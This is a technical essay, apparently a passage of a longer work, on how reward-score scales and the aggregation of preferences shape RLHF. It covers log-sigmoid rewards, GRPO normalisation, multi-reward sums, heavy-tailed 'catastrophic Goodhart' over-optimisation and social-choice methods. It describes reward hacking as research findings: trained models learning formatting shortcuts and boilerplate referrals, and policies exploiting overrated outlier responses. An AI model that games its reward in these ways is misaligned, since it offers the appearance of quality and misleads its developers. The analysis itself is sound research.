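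Using the set means giving up a complete ranking and the single average that training maximises. A developer who averages over the set to get one number has returned to a single scale, here a weight of 0.5. Someone must also decide where the set ends, and a limit of exactly 0.6 is no easier to defend than an exact weight. The set also doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability, since both appear as disagreement, and Chang wants decision theory to separate them.

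Incomplete preferences also allow a series of reasonable-looking swaps to end badly. Someone who holds S+ may accept F in exchange, since S+ isn't better, and then accept S for F, which leaves her with a worse draft than she started with. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up, but then her choices depend on her history as well as the options on offer. Chang has argued that accepting such a series of swaps is sometimes fine.

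Developers can also keep the reward as a vector, with separate scores for humour and dignity, and discard only the drafts that another draft matches or beats on every score. Bertsimas and colleagues did something similar for liver transplants in 2020. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical US data, recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance separately, and left policymakers to choose among the undominated policies.

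This approach avoids exchange rates by ranking very few pairs of options. In Wang's example, neither preventing the Holocaust nor having a piece of cake dominates the other, because each is better on some component. Vectors also can't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones, since a shopper can value two baskets of fruit equally without either dominating the other. Each component needs its own scale, too. If the humour scores come from comparisons of which draft is funnier, the question of how much funnier arises again. Once a developer adds the components together, as with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the weights become exchange rates.

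Deferring to a person suits chatbots better than most systems, because the person is already there. But deferring is slower and loses the convenience of delegation. Wang notes that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. The system must also recognise which choices are hard. An even split in its probabilities isn't enough to show this, because the split could also mean that the options are equally good or that the system knows too little.

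When a system recognises a hard choice and a person can't decide in time, it can pick at random or change its own objectives until it has a preference. Wang says no known technology lets AI systems change their objectives the way people do, and he is unsure anyone should want them to, because a system that revises its own goals may move them away from ours.

For the eulogy, a developer could get much of what Chang wants from an ordinary reward model. "Would you like it to be funny or solemn?" is also a response, and if annotators prefer it to both drafts, the reward model can give it a higher number than F, S or S+ without anyone having to say how the drafts compare. Training will then make the language model ask. But it would learn to ask when annotators like to be asked, and people may well prefer a finished draft to a question even when the choice ought to be theirs.

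## How the choice of scale changes what training produces

The five views disagree about what reward scores mean, but a developer needs to settle the disagreement only if two scales with the same ranking produce noticeably different models. They do in the KL-penalised calculation, where changing the scores from (0, 2, 3) to (0, 1, 3) more than halves the share of response B at λ = 1. However, that calculation describes the exact optimum, which real training does not reach. The direct test is to change a reward model's scale while keeping its ranking, then train a language model on each version.

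Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, ran this test with a scale they derived from a goal.

### Rewarding the chance of beating a reference

Suppose every response is either good or not good, and the developer wants the starting model's responses with the bad ones filtered out. One way is to draw a response, keep it with a probability equal to its chance of being good, and otherwise draw again. By Bayes' rule, each response's share of the kept ones is proportional to its starting probability times its chance of being good. Training on a reward r with a KL penalty of weight λ gives each response a share proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ). At λ = 1, the two results match if r is the logarithm of the response's chance of being good. With the same reward, other values of λ make the filter stricter or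 looser.

A Bradley-Terry model can't say how likely a response is to be good, because only the differences between its scores mean anything. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if it beats a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, and the new reward is the logarithm of that probability:

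u = log [1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))].

They call this the log-sigmoid-centered transformation ("sigmoid" is another name for the logistic curve). It keeps the order of the responses to each prompt. Well below the reference, u rises almost one for one with r, but above the reference it flattens out and stays below zero.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. The raw rewards differ by 2.3, so training at λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the 99.9% response against the 99% response by 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. They find the tenfold factor excessive because a person would see little difference between two responses that both almost always beat a good reference.

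That argument is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model that the derivation assumes. Under that model, people comparing the two responses directly would choose the 99.9% response 91% of the time, which is surprising if they see little difference. The argument works only if most people can prefer a response that is barely better, as critics of the frequency view maintain. Wang and colleagues accept this, and write that Bradley-Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities". They also have a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's values, which is that a learned reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart.

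The reference affects the result too. On the scores (0, 1, 3), the erratic model has a higher average than the steady one, but the transformation can reverse their order.

| Reference | Rewards of A, B, C | Always B | Half A, half C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A | −0.69, −0.31, −0.05 | −0.31 | −0.37 |
| B | −1.31, −0.69, −0.13 | −0.69 | −0.72 |
| C | −3.05, −2.13, −0.69 | −2.13 | −1.87 |

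The steady model wins with A or B as the reference, and the erratic model wins again with C. Wang and colleagues say the developer can choose the reference. Their default is the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on the prompt, reasoning that this represents a good response the model can already produce.

### What the transformation changed

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparisons, about 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. They fitted a small reward model (220 million parameters) for each quality. They then trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". They repeated the training with many penalty weights to compare models at the same distance from the starting model.

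Two models evaluated the results. One was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and the other was a larger PaLM 2 model asked which response was better. Both judged that the transformed reward produced the better model at every distance from the starting model. The transformed reward also led to fewer responses with very low or very high scores. Models trained on raw rewards had learned shortcuts, such as formatting helpful answers as lists and responding to harmful requests by telling the user to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Models trained on the transformed reward did both much less.

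The reward model and its ranking were the same in both cases, so the scale alone made a visible difference. In a further run, subtracting the reference score without applying the curve changed nothing, as theory predicts when a constant is added to all of a prompt's rewards. In another, applying the curve without the reference made the model worse than raw rewards did. The wine-stain scores (0, 2, 3), (100, 102, 103) and (−7, −5, −4) fit the comparisons equally well, but the curve squeezes the scores around 100 to almost exactly zero, which leaves nothing to learn, and hardly alters those around −5. A curved transformation needs a meaningful zero for each prompt, and comparisons don't provide one.

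These experiments are two years old, and both the policy and the reward models were tiny by current standards. The larger reward model used as a judge may also have shared some errors with the one used for training, since both learned from the same data. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have less uniform results. They use larger models and mostly change the scale in a different way, by dividing rewards by their spread.

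### Dividing by the spread

Training software often rescales rewards to keep learning stable. The size of the effect depends on how many responses share the same scaling factor. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO programs subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, both computed once from a calibration data set. Because the same two constants apply to every prompt, this affine transformation affects the best policy only by changing the strength of the KL penalty, which these programs subtract after rescaling.

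Some programs recompute the spread of rewards for every training batch, an option that *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes. The unit of reward then changes from batch to batch, and the balance between reward and penalty can change with it. *REINFORCE++* (2025) mostly avoids this by subtracting the penalty first and then normalising over a batch of typically 1,024 or more, which is large enough to keep the mean and spread nearly constant.

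GRPO divides by the spread of scores among the handful of responses to a single prompt. Two responses that score 5.0 and 5.1 become −1 and +1, and so do two that score 0 and 10. Both pairs therefore give the model the same push. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the gap, so training uses only which response won. Larger groups keep the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt but still lose their absolute size.

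Losing information about the size of rewards should do the most harm when chance affects the reward a response receives, because a ranking isn't enough there. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested such a case by training Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The model answered with a probability between 1% and 99%, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual laboratory result. A model maximizes this reward on average by reporting the true probability.

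Suppose the true chance is 70% and the group contains two predictions, 70% and 80%. If the effect occurs, 80% scores higher by 0.13. If it doesn't, 70% scores higher by 0.41. The 70% prediction has the better average score, because 0.3 × 0.41 is more than 0.7 × 0.13. GRPO's division makes both gaps the same size, so only how often each prediction scores higher matters, and 80% scores higher seven times out of ten. By the same reasoning, 90% then beats 80%, and training pushes the prediction up towards 99%.

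Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern. With standard GRPO, the average difference between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.292. When they removed the division and changed nothing else, it fell to 0.036, about the same as with PPO. Accuracy at calling the outcome likely or unlikely hardly changed (67% and 68%), since predictions of 99% and 70% both count as "likely". A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the large change in the predicted probabilities.

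The division also changes how much each prompt counts. When rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their spread is smallest on prompts the model nearly always gets right or wrong, so dividing by it gives those prompts extra weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this the question-level difficulty bias. The paper's remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes the division and produced similar accuracy with shorter wrong answers. But it also removes a correction for length, which could by itself explain the shorter answers.

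Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the bias. If p is the model's success rate on a prompt, training without GRPO's division raises the average of p. Training with the division and large groups raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result they credit to earlier work. Since 2 arcsin √p increases with p, the division changes the scale but keeps the ranking of success rates. On the raw scale, going from 5% to 10% on one prompt counts as much as going from 50% to 55% on another. On the arcsine scale, it counts nearly twice as much (0.19 against 0.10).

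They applied the formulas to 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Dividing by the spread of the rewards raised the share of the training signal that went to problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. For groups of eight responses, the share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%. They then simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with a single adjustable number for each prompt in place of a language model. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached a success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Some of that lead may come from faster training, because the spread of right-or-wrong rewards is at most 0.5, and dividing by it makes every step at least twice as large.

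Both scales give the highest score to the same model, one that solves every problem, so the choice between them matters only while the model can't do that. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the division adjusts the step size to each prompt, and prove that under mild conditions it speeds up convergence. In their experiments on maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, different ways of normalising gave statistically indistinguishable results. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* also reports small effects from the division in most of its tests. In one test that rewarded variety among the answers, the division shifted the mix of answers at which training settles by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predicted mix.

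So the division has little effect when the reward only marks answers right or wrong, but a large effect when the size of the reward determines how to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Preference scores for chat answers probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Adding several rewards together

Developers usually want several things at once, such as helpful and harmless answers, and they usually add the rewards for each, perhaps with weights. The sum implies how much harmlessness makes up for a given loss of helpfulness. Raw Bradley-Terry rewards are measured in log-odds, so that tradeoff depends on how consistently annotators chose.

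Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses, each judged against a reference on two qualities. The balanced response wins 90% of the time on each quality, while the lopsided one wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Raw rewards measured relative to the reference are the logarithms of the odds of winning, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the odds. This gives 9 × 9 = 81 for the balanced response and 0.82 × 99 = 81 for the lopsided one, so training at λ = 1 favours neither. The transformed rewards are the logarithms of the win rates, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the win rates. This gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the lopsided one, so training multiplies the odds of producing the balanced response rather than the lopsided one by about 1.8.

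The transformation also makes the exchange rate between qualities depend on the response. It multiplies a small gain in raw reward by roughly the chance of losing to the reference, which is 0.55 at a win rate of 45% and 0.01 at 99%. For the lopsided response, a small gain in its weak quality therefore counts 55 times as much as an equal gain in its strong one.

The product of the win rates is the probability that a response is good on both counts if the two judgements are independent, which they may not be. Suppose half of all annotators find frank advice about drug doses both helpful and harmless, and the other half find it neither. Each win rate is 50% and their product is 25%, but 50% of annotators think the response is good on both counts. If instead the half who found it helpful also found it harmful, and the other half found it unhelpful but harmless, the win rates would be the same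 but no annotator would think it good on both counts.

Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with the best weighted sum of raw rewards, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better in training at every distance from the starting model, and also in best-of-n with up to 191 draws. The best-of-n result counts against the view that only the ranking matters. A monotone transformation of a single reward doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, but transforming each reward before adding them can, because the ranking of the totals depends on the gaps between scores on each reward.

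The test favours their method because it counts whether a response passes both thresholds, not by how much, and the transformation is designed to produce responses that pass both. A developer who would accept a slightly less harmless model in return for a much more helpful one would want a different test. The developer also makes a judgement in choosing the references, which serve the same purpose as weights in an ordinary sum. A low reference for helpfulness makes the helpfulness reward flatten early, so training concentrates on harmlessness.

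Later work on several rewards has concentrated on GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that summing the rewards and then dividing the total by its spread discards information. When two responses are each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, training favors the better response equally strongly whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although that response meets one goal in the first case and both in the second. Their method, GDPO, divides each reward by its own spread before adding them.

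In one test, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools. One reward scored the correctness of a call from −3 to 3, and another was 0 or 1 for using the required format. Choosing those ranges also set how many points of correctness the format was worth.

| Model | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
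| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division cured the overconfidence about genes, but here it produced a model that never used the right format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible cause is that rewards vary much more on some prompts than on others. When all the responses to a prompt make equally good calls and differ only in format, their rewards are close together, and the division enlarges that small difference so that it affects training as much as a large one would. Without the division, these prompts have much less influence than prompts where correctness varies by several points.

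*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar effect in another system with two rewards. When the rewards were added at their original scales, the one that varied more dominated the sum, in proportion to the ratio of the standard deviations. Accuracy peaked early and then gradually fell, but it stayed at its peak when each reward was normalised separately.

GDPO replaces one arbitrary weighting of goals with another. After it divides each goal's scores by their standard deviation, meeting a goal that half the responses meet adds 2 points compared with missing it. In a group of 16, the difference is 4.1 points if only one response meets the goal, or if all but one do, so a goal's weight depends on how the current model performs and changes as the model improves. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, considers separate normalisation better partly because training no longer treats captions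 with equal totals as identical. But equal totals are supposed to mean equally good captions, so if the weights are right, training should treat those captions alike. This argument for separate normalisation therefore assumes that the weights are wrong.

The trained model doesn't always reflect the exchange rate written into its reward, either. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They explain that the length limit is so much easier to satisfy that the model meets it first whatever the weight.

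Giving the length reward only to correct answers did work. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The conditional reward resembles the transformed sum because under both, a response can't make up for being wrong or harmful by doing well on something else.

### When a few responses have enormous scores

The scale also determines whether the KL penalty can protect a language model against its reward model's mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail completely. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

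Their result concerns rewards with heavy tails, where the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. Suppose this chance is 1/t³ for the starting model. A policy can then raise the average score by more than 10 by producing responses that score above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaving exactly like the starting model.

| Scores above | Starting chance | New share | KL divergence |
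|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The higher the scores the policy aims for, the less it has to change. In the bottom row it behaves like the starting model 99.999% of the time, and almost all the gain in average score comes from a rare response that the reward model greatly overrates. If the chance fell as e^(−t) instead, the same shares would require a KL divergence close to 10 however large t was.

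Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the scores of the starting model's responses have heavy tails, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, such a policy may be no more useful than the starting model. But they also prove that if the errors have light tails and are unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily good.

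Heavy tails depend on the scale, because a monotone transformation can create or remove them. Percentiles can't have them because they never exceed 1, and the log-sigmoid reward can't take extremely high values because it never exceeds 0. So whether a KL penalty protects against a faulty reward model can depend on which of two scales the developer uses, even when both give the same ranking.

It isn't clear that current reward models have the problem. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of scores from two open reward models, and most of them looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and an average reward only about 0.02 higher. They did not test proprietary models, and a better search might find worse cases. Yet Gao and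 colleagues had found in 2023 that true quality falls when training goes too far, which shouldn't happen if tails are light and errors are independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, and that responses that score too high tend to be bad in other ways too.

Capping the scores therefore delays over-optimisation but does not prevent it. Suppose the starting model produces a piece of gibberish once in a billion responses, and the reward model scores it 30 points above everything else. With a penalty of λ = 1, training on raw scores makes the model produce almost nothing but gibberish. With the log-sigmoid reward, and ordinary responses at the reference, training at most doubles the odds, to two in a billion. But the gibberish still ranks highest, so with a weaker penalty of λ = 0.03, training on the same reward makes the model produce it over 90% of the time. This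 matters because Wang and colleagues had to use weaker penalties with their transformed reward to move the model as far as the raw reward did.

### Compression as a choice about risk

Preferences over gambles fix a scale up to affine changes, so applying any curve to that scale changes which gambles over responses the developer appears to prefer. A curve that flattens at the top gives less credit for turning a good answer into an excellent one than for turning a bad answer into a good one. Economists call a person with such a utility curve risk-averse. In the table of references, the log-sigmoid curve moved the preference from the erratic model to the steady one when the reference was A or B.

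A developer can want either an uneven model or a steady one, depending on how its answers will be selected. Balashankar and colleagues applied different curves to percentiles for different cases. Their curve for keeping the best of four answers favours an uneven model, which has a better chance of producing something excellent, while their curve for attackers who keep the worst answer favours a steady one.

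Wang and colleagues give two reasons for compression, diminishing value and unreliable scores, which lead to different advice. If an excellent answer is worth only slightly more than a good one, the developer should keep compressing however accurate the reward model becomes. If the problem is that high scores are often mistakes, better reward models will make compression unnecessary, and a developer who keeps it will give up excellent answers without any benefit. Their experiments don't separate these explanations, since compression would look good under either one with a small and fallible reward model.

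Clipping is a crude form of compression that replaces every score above an upper limit with that limit, and often raises every score below a lower limit to that lower limit. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) advises loose limits because the best ones are hard to find in a limited number of trials. An upper limit makes training more cautious, as the log-sigmoid curve does, while a lower limit makes it less cautious because it hides how bad the worst outcomes are.

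Kwa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a stock-trading program, where the true rewards are heavy-tailed and large gains and losses are what matter. Suppose the program earns 1 on each of 99 days and loses 500 on the hundredth. It loses about 4 per day on average. If the developer clips daily rewards to between −1 and 1, the average becomes a gain of 0.98, and training will reinforce the strategy. The log-sigmoid curve avoids this mistake because it is almost straight below the reference, so a large loss keeps nearly its full penalty, but only if the reward model scored that loss correctly.

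## Putting many people on one scale

The trading program's gains of 1 and loss of 500 are sums of money, so a developer can add them up. A reward model fitted to many annotators adds up different people's gains and losses in the same way, but it is much less clear that these share a unit.

### Comparing gains between people

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms poorer students.

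Suppose 60% of users prefer a general answer to one about the grant by 0.1, and the other 40% prefer the grant answer by 1. The grant answer's average value is then higher by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

This calculation assumes that a 1 on a poorer student's scale is ten times as much as a 0.1 on a richer student's, which neither student's own choices can confirm. Even choices between gambles leave the unit of each person's scale arbitrary, so we can divide every poorer student's utilities by ten without changing any of their choices. The grant answer's advantage then shrinks to 0.04, against 0.06 for the general answer, and the general answer wins. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison, and Harsanyi's proposal to add up utilities measured from choices between gambles needs a solution to it too.

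A common remedy is to normalise, by giving each person's worst response a 0 and their best a 1. This assumes that everyone has equally much at stake between their best and worst responses. With only two answers on the list, every student's gap becomes 1 and the general answer wins by 60 to 40, so averaging turns into majority voting. Now add a third answer that gives a wrong deadline. If richer students value the general, grant and wrong answers at 1, 0.9 and 0, and poorer students value them at 0, 1 and 0, the original gaps return and the grant answer wins. The result therefore depends on a response that nobody wants to send. (Dividing each annotator's payments by their spread relies on a similar assumption.)

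Bradley-Terry models instead use noise to put people on one scale. The version for many users multiplies each person's utility gap between two answers by a number β, and a logistic curve converts the result into the probability of choosing one answer over the other. Researchers call β the temperature, although a higher β means less noise. If everyone has the same β, two people who each choose an answer 73% of the time must have the same gap. But a careless reader with a strong preference can choose that answer as often as a careful reader with a weak preference.

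Even when everyone does share one β, its value matters.

| β | Richer students choose the general answer | Poorer students choose it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 10 | 73% | under 0.1% | 44% |
| 50 | 99% | almost never | 60% |

At β = 1 the grant answer correctly leads, and a single fitted reward puts it ahead by 0.31, close to the true average of 0.34. At β = 50 nearly everyone chooses their preferred answer every time, so a gap of 0.1 produces about as many votes per person as a gap of 1, and the larger group's answer wins. The lead switches at a β of about 16.

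### A fitted reward as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with more than two responses, a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to a mixed population ranks the responses by Borda count, a score used in voting. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random other response from the comparison data.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ranking responses by reward produces the same order as ranking them by average win rate. At the best fit, raising or lowering one response's reward no longer reduces the penalty. This happens only when the response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average. Since the predicted average rises with the reward, the two rankings must match. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response.

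As a result, the winner can depend on which responses the developer happened to compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the third response makes up 2% of the responses in the data and the other two share the rest equally, the second response gets the highest reward, but at 4% the first does. More data won't help, because the third response's share affects the Borda count itself.

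Borda counts can also favour a response that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of users value long summaries at 4, another third value short ones at 4, and everyone values medium ones at 1. The last third value long and short summaries at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones 1, but medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against either. Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency more favourably, as a preference for compromise over polarising responses.

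Shirali and colleagues tested how often this happens with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as responses and inferred each political group's rewards from its answers. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The inferred rewards depend on an assumed choice formula, but the results still show that the Borda count is sensitive to which options are compared most often.

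Language models make this worse because they produce many near-copies of one answer. Each copy is another opponent, so it changes the average win rate of the other answers. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. The developer then has to decide when two answers count as similar.

Annotators can also exploit the Borda count. Someone who slightly prefers one of the two leading answers has an incentive to say the other is worse than answers she thinks are poor, since every lost comparison lowers the other's Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues list this as a vulnerability. They propose giving each response a distribution of scores, so that disagreement appears as a wide spread. On Anthropic's data, which mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, marking down responses with a wide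 spread made the reward model much less likely to favour jailbroken responses, which evade a chatbot's safety training.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a developer can lose this way. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method reaches, for the population where that ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula with the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

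If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the utility gap, averaging the probabilities over people would also average the gaps, so the response with the highest average utility would win more than half of its comparisons against any other. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps but flattens for large ones, so averaging its probabilities gives too little weight to people with large gaps.

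Their proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a population whose votes split evenly on every pair of responses. With β = 4.6 and a long list of responses, this happens if about 2.3% of users value one response at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining users value that response at 0 and the others at 0.01. That response has an average utility of 0.0229, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, but no method can identify it from the votes, because relabelling the responses would produce the same data. A method that guesses will almost always pick one of the others, when the best response has 2.34 times the average utility.

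The general bound is (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope from 0 to β. It applies to every method when each user supplies one comparison, and to reward-model training even when users supply more. The table gives the worst cases that the formulas imply without a KL limit.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Distortion of reward-model training |
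|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.11 and 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.3 | between 3.1 and 5.5 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | between 8.0 and 25 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 25 | between 47 and 625 |

Gölz and colleagues consider 4.6 a plausible β and call 2.34 a quite reasonable guarantee. The guarantee is for the worst case, so ordinary populations may lose much less.

Distortion is a ratio, so it also needs a meaningful zero. Suppose richer students value the general and grant answers at 0.1 and 0, while poorer students value them at 0 and 1. Sending everyone the general answer then gives an average value of 0.06, while the grant answer would give 0.4, which is 6.7 times as much. If richer students value the answers at 1 and 0.9 instead, all the gaps and choices stay the same, but the averages become 0.6 and 0.94 and the ratio falls to 1.6. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 is, as Gölz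 and colleagues note, a weaker assumption than the usual normalisations, but comparisons still cannot establish it.

Limiting the KL divergence from the starting model can make reward-model training far worse, because the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The following case uses their construction with β = 10.

| Response | Value to 999 users in 1,000 | Value to the remaining user | Average |
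|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Tolerable | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

Suppose almost every comparison involves the popular response, and the other two each make up one in 2,000 of the responses in the data. The niche response wins 0.10% of its comparisons with the popular one, and the tolerable response wins 0.06%, because the one unusual user always votes for the niche response. The niche response therefore gets a higher reward than the tolerable one, although 73% of choices between the two favour the tolerable one. If the starting model splits its answers between these two and almost never gives the popular response, a tight KL limit means training can do little except shift probability between them. Training then favours the niche response, which yields a hundredth of the available utility.

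The example works only if the comparison data look very different from the starting model's answers. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad reward-model training can be when the data match those answers.

### Nash learning and win rates

Nash learning from human feedback does not assign each response a reward. Instead, the developer estimates, for any two responses, how often people prefer one to the other. Training then treats two policies as players in a game, where each player's payoff is how often its responses are preferred to the other's. The result is a Nash equilibrium policy, meaning that no rival's responses are preferred to its own more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a KL penalty for each player and proves that its algorithm converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

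*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that no reward can fit preferences that run in cycles. A population can have a cycle even if each person in it is consistent. Suppose that 20% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and 40% rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y with 60% of the votes, Y beats Z with 60%, and Z beats X with 80%. Z has the highest Borda count, so training on a reward model without a KL penalty would produce Z every time, although most people prefer Y to Z. The Nash policy gives Y 60% of the time and X and Z 20% each.

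Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning reaches the lowest possible distortion in their table. This guarantee holds for any starting model, any KL limit and any choice of comparison pairs, measured against the best policy within that limit. In the niche-response example, Nash learning would choose the tolerable response, because the opponents in the game are policies that training could produce.

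Using win rates still involves a cardinal assumption, because the game averages them and the sizes of the gaps between them affect the result. In the cycle above, replacing each win rate with its log-odds keeps their order but gives Y 63% of the time instead of 60%. Recording only which response the majority prefers gives each response a third of the time. The plain win rate is the most natural of these payoffs, because it is a frequency that anyone can check by asking people. It also counts every person's vote equally, however much they have at stake. Nash learning therefore picks the general answer for the college students at β = 50, just as reward-model training does. The distortion guarantee limits the resulting loss of utility, but it depends on assuming that everyone has the same β and utilities between 0 and 1.

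### Axioms for combining comparisons

Another way to judge a method, without measuring anyone's utility, is to check whether it meets conditions that any fair method should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests two such conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the method ranks the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, the method returns it.

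A Bradley-Terry model that can score each response separately satisfies Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count. Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards are instead weighted sums of known features, the Bradley-Terry fit can violate both conditions, as can fits with a wide family of other convex penalties.

Suppose a reward can depend only on formality and clarity. Everyone prefers the clearer of two equally formal responses, 75% of people like formality, and 25% dislike it.

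| Response | Formality | Clarity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0 | 21 | −0.007 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The 75% rank the responses 1, 2, 3, 4, and the 25% rank them 3, 4, 2, 1. Everyone prefers response 3 to response 4, but the best fit to equal numbers of comparisons on every pair scores response 4 higher. Response 1 beats both response 2 and response 4 with 75% of the votes, so fitting both results calls for similar gaps in score. A large weight on formality separates 1 from 2 but puts 1 too far above 4. A negative weight on clarity narrows the gap between 1 and 4, because 1 is much clearer. Response 3 is only one point clearer than 4, so the unanimous preference for 3 has too little influence on the fit to prevent the negative weight.

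Halpern and colleagues report that a later proof shows the same failure in richer kinds of reward model. They doubt that perfect unanimity is common, but think a model that fails this way ignores the strongest possible signal of agreement.

Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that meets both conditions. It starts from Copeland's rule, which scores a response by how many others it beats by majority, and allows only rankings that respect unanimous preferences. But the rule returns a ranking, and many sets of weights produce the same ranking with different gaps between scores. A developer who trains with a KL penalty would still have to choose among those weights.

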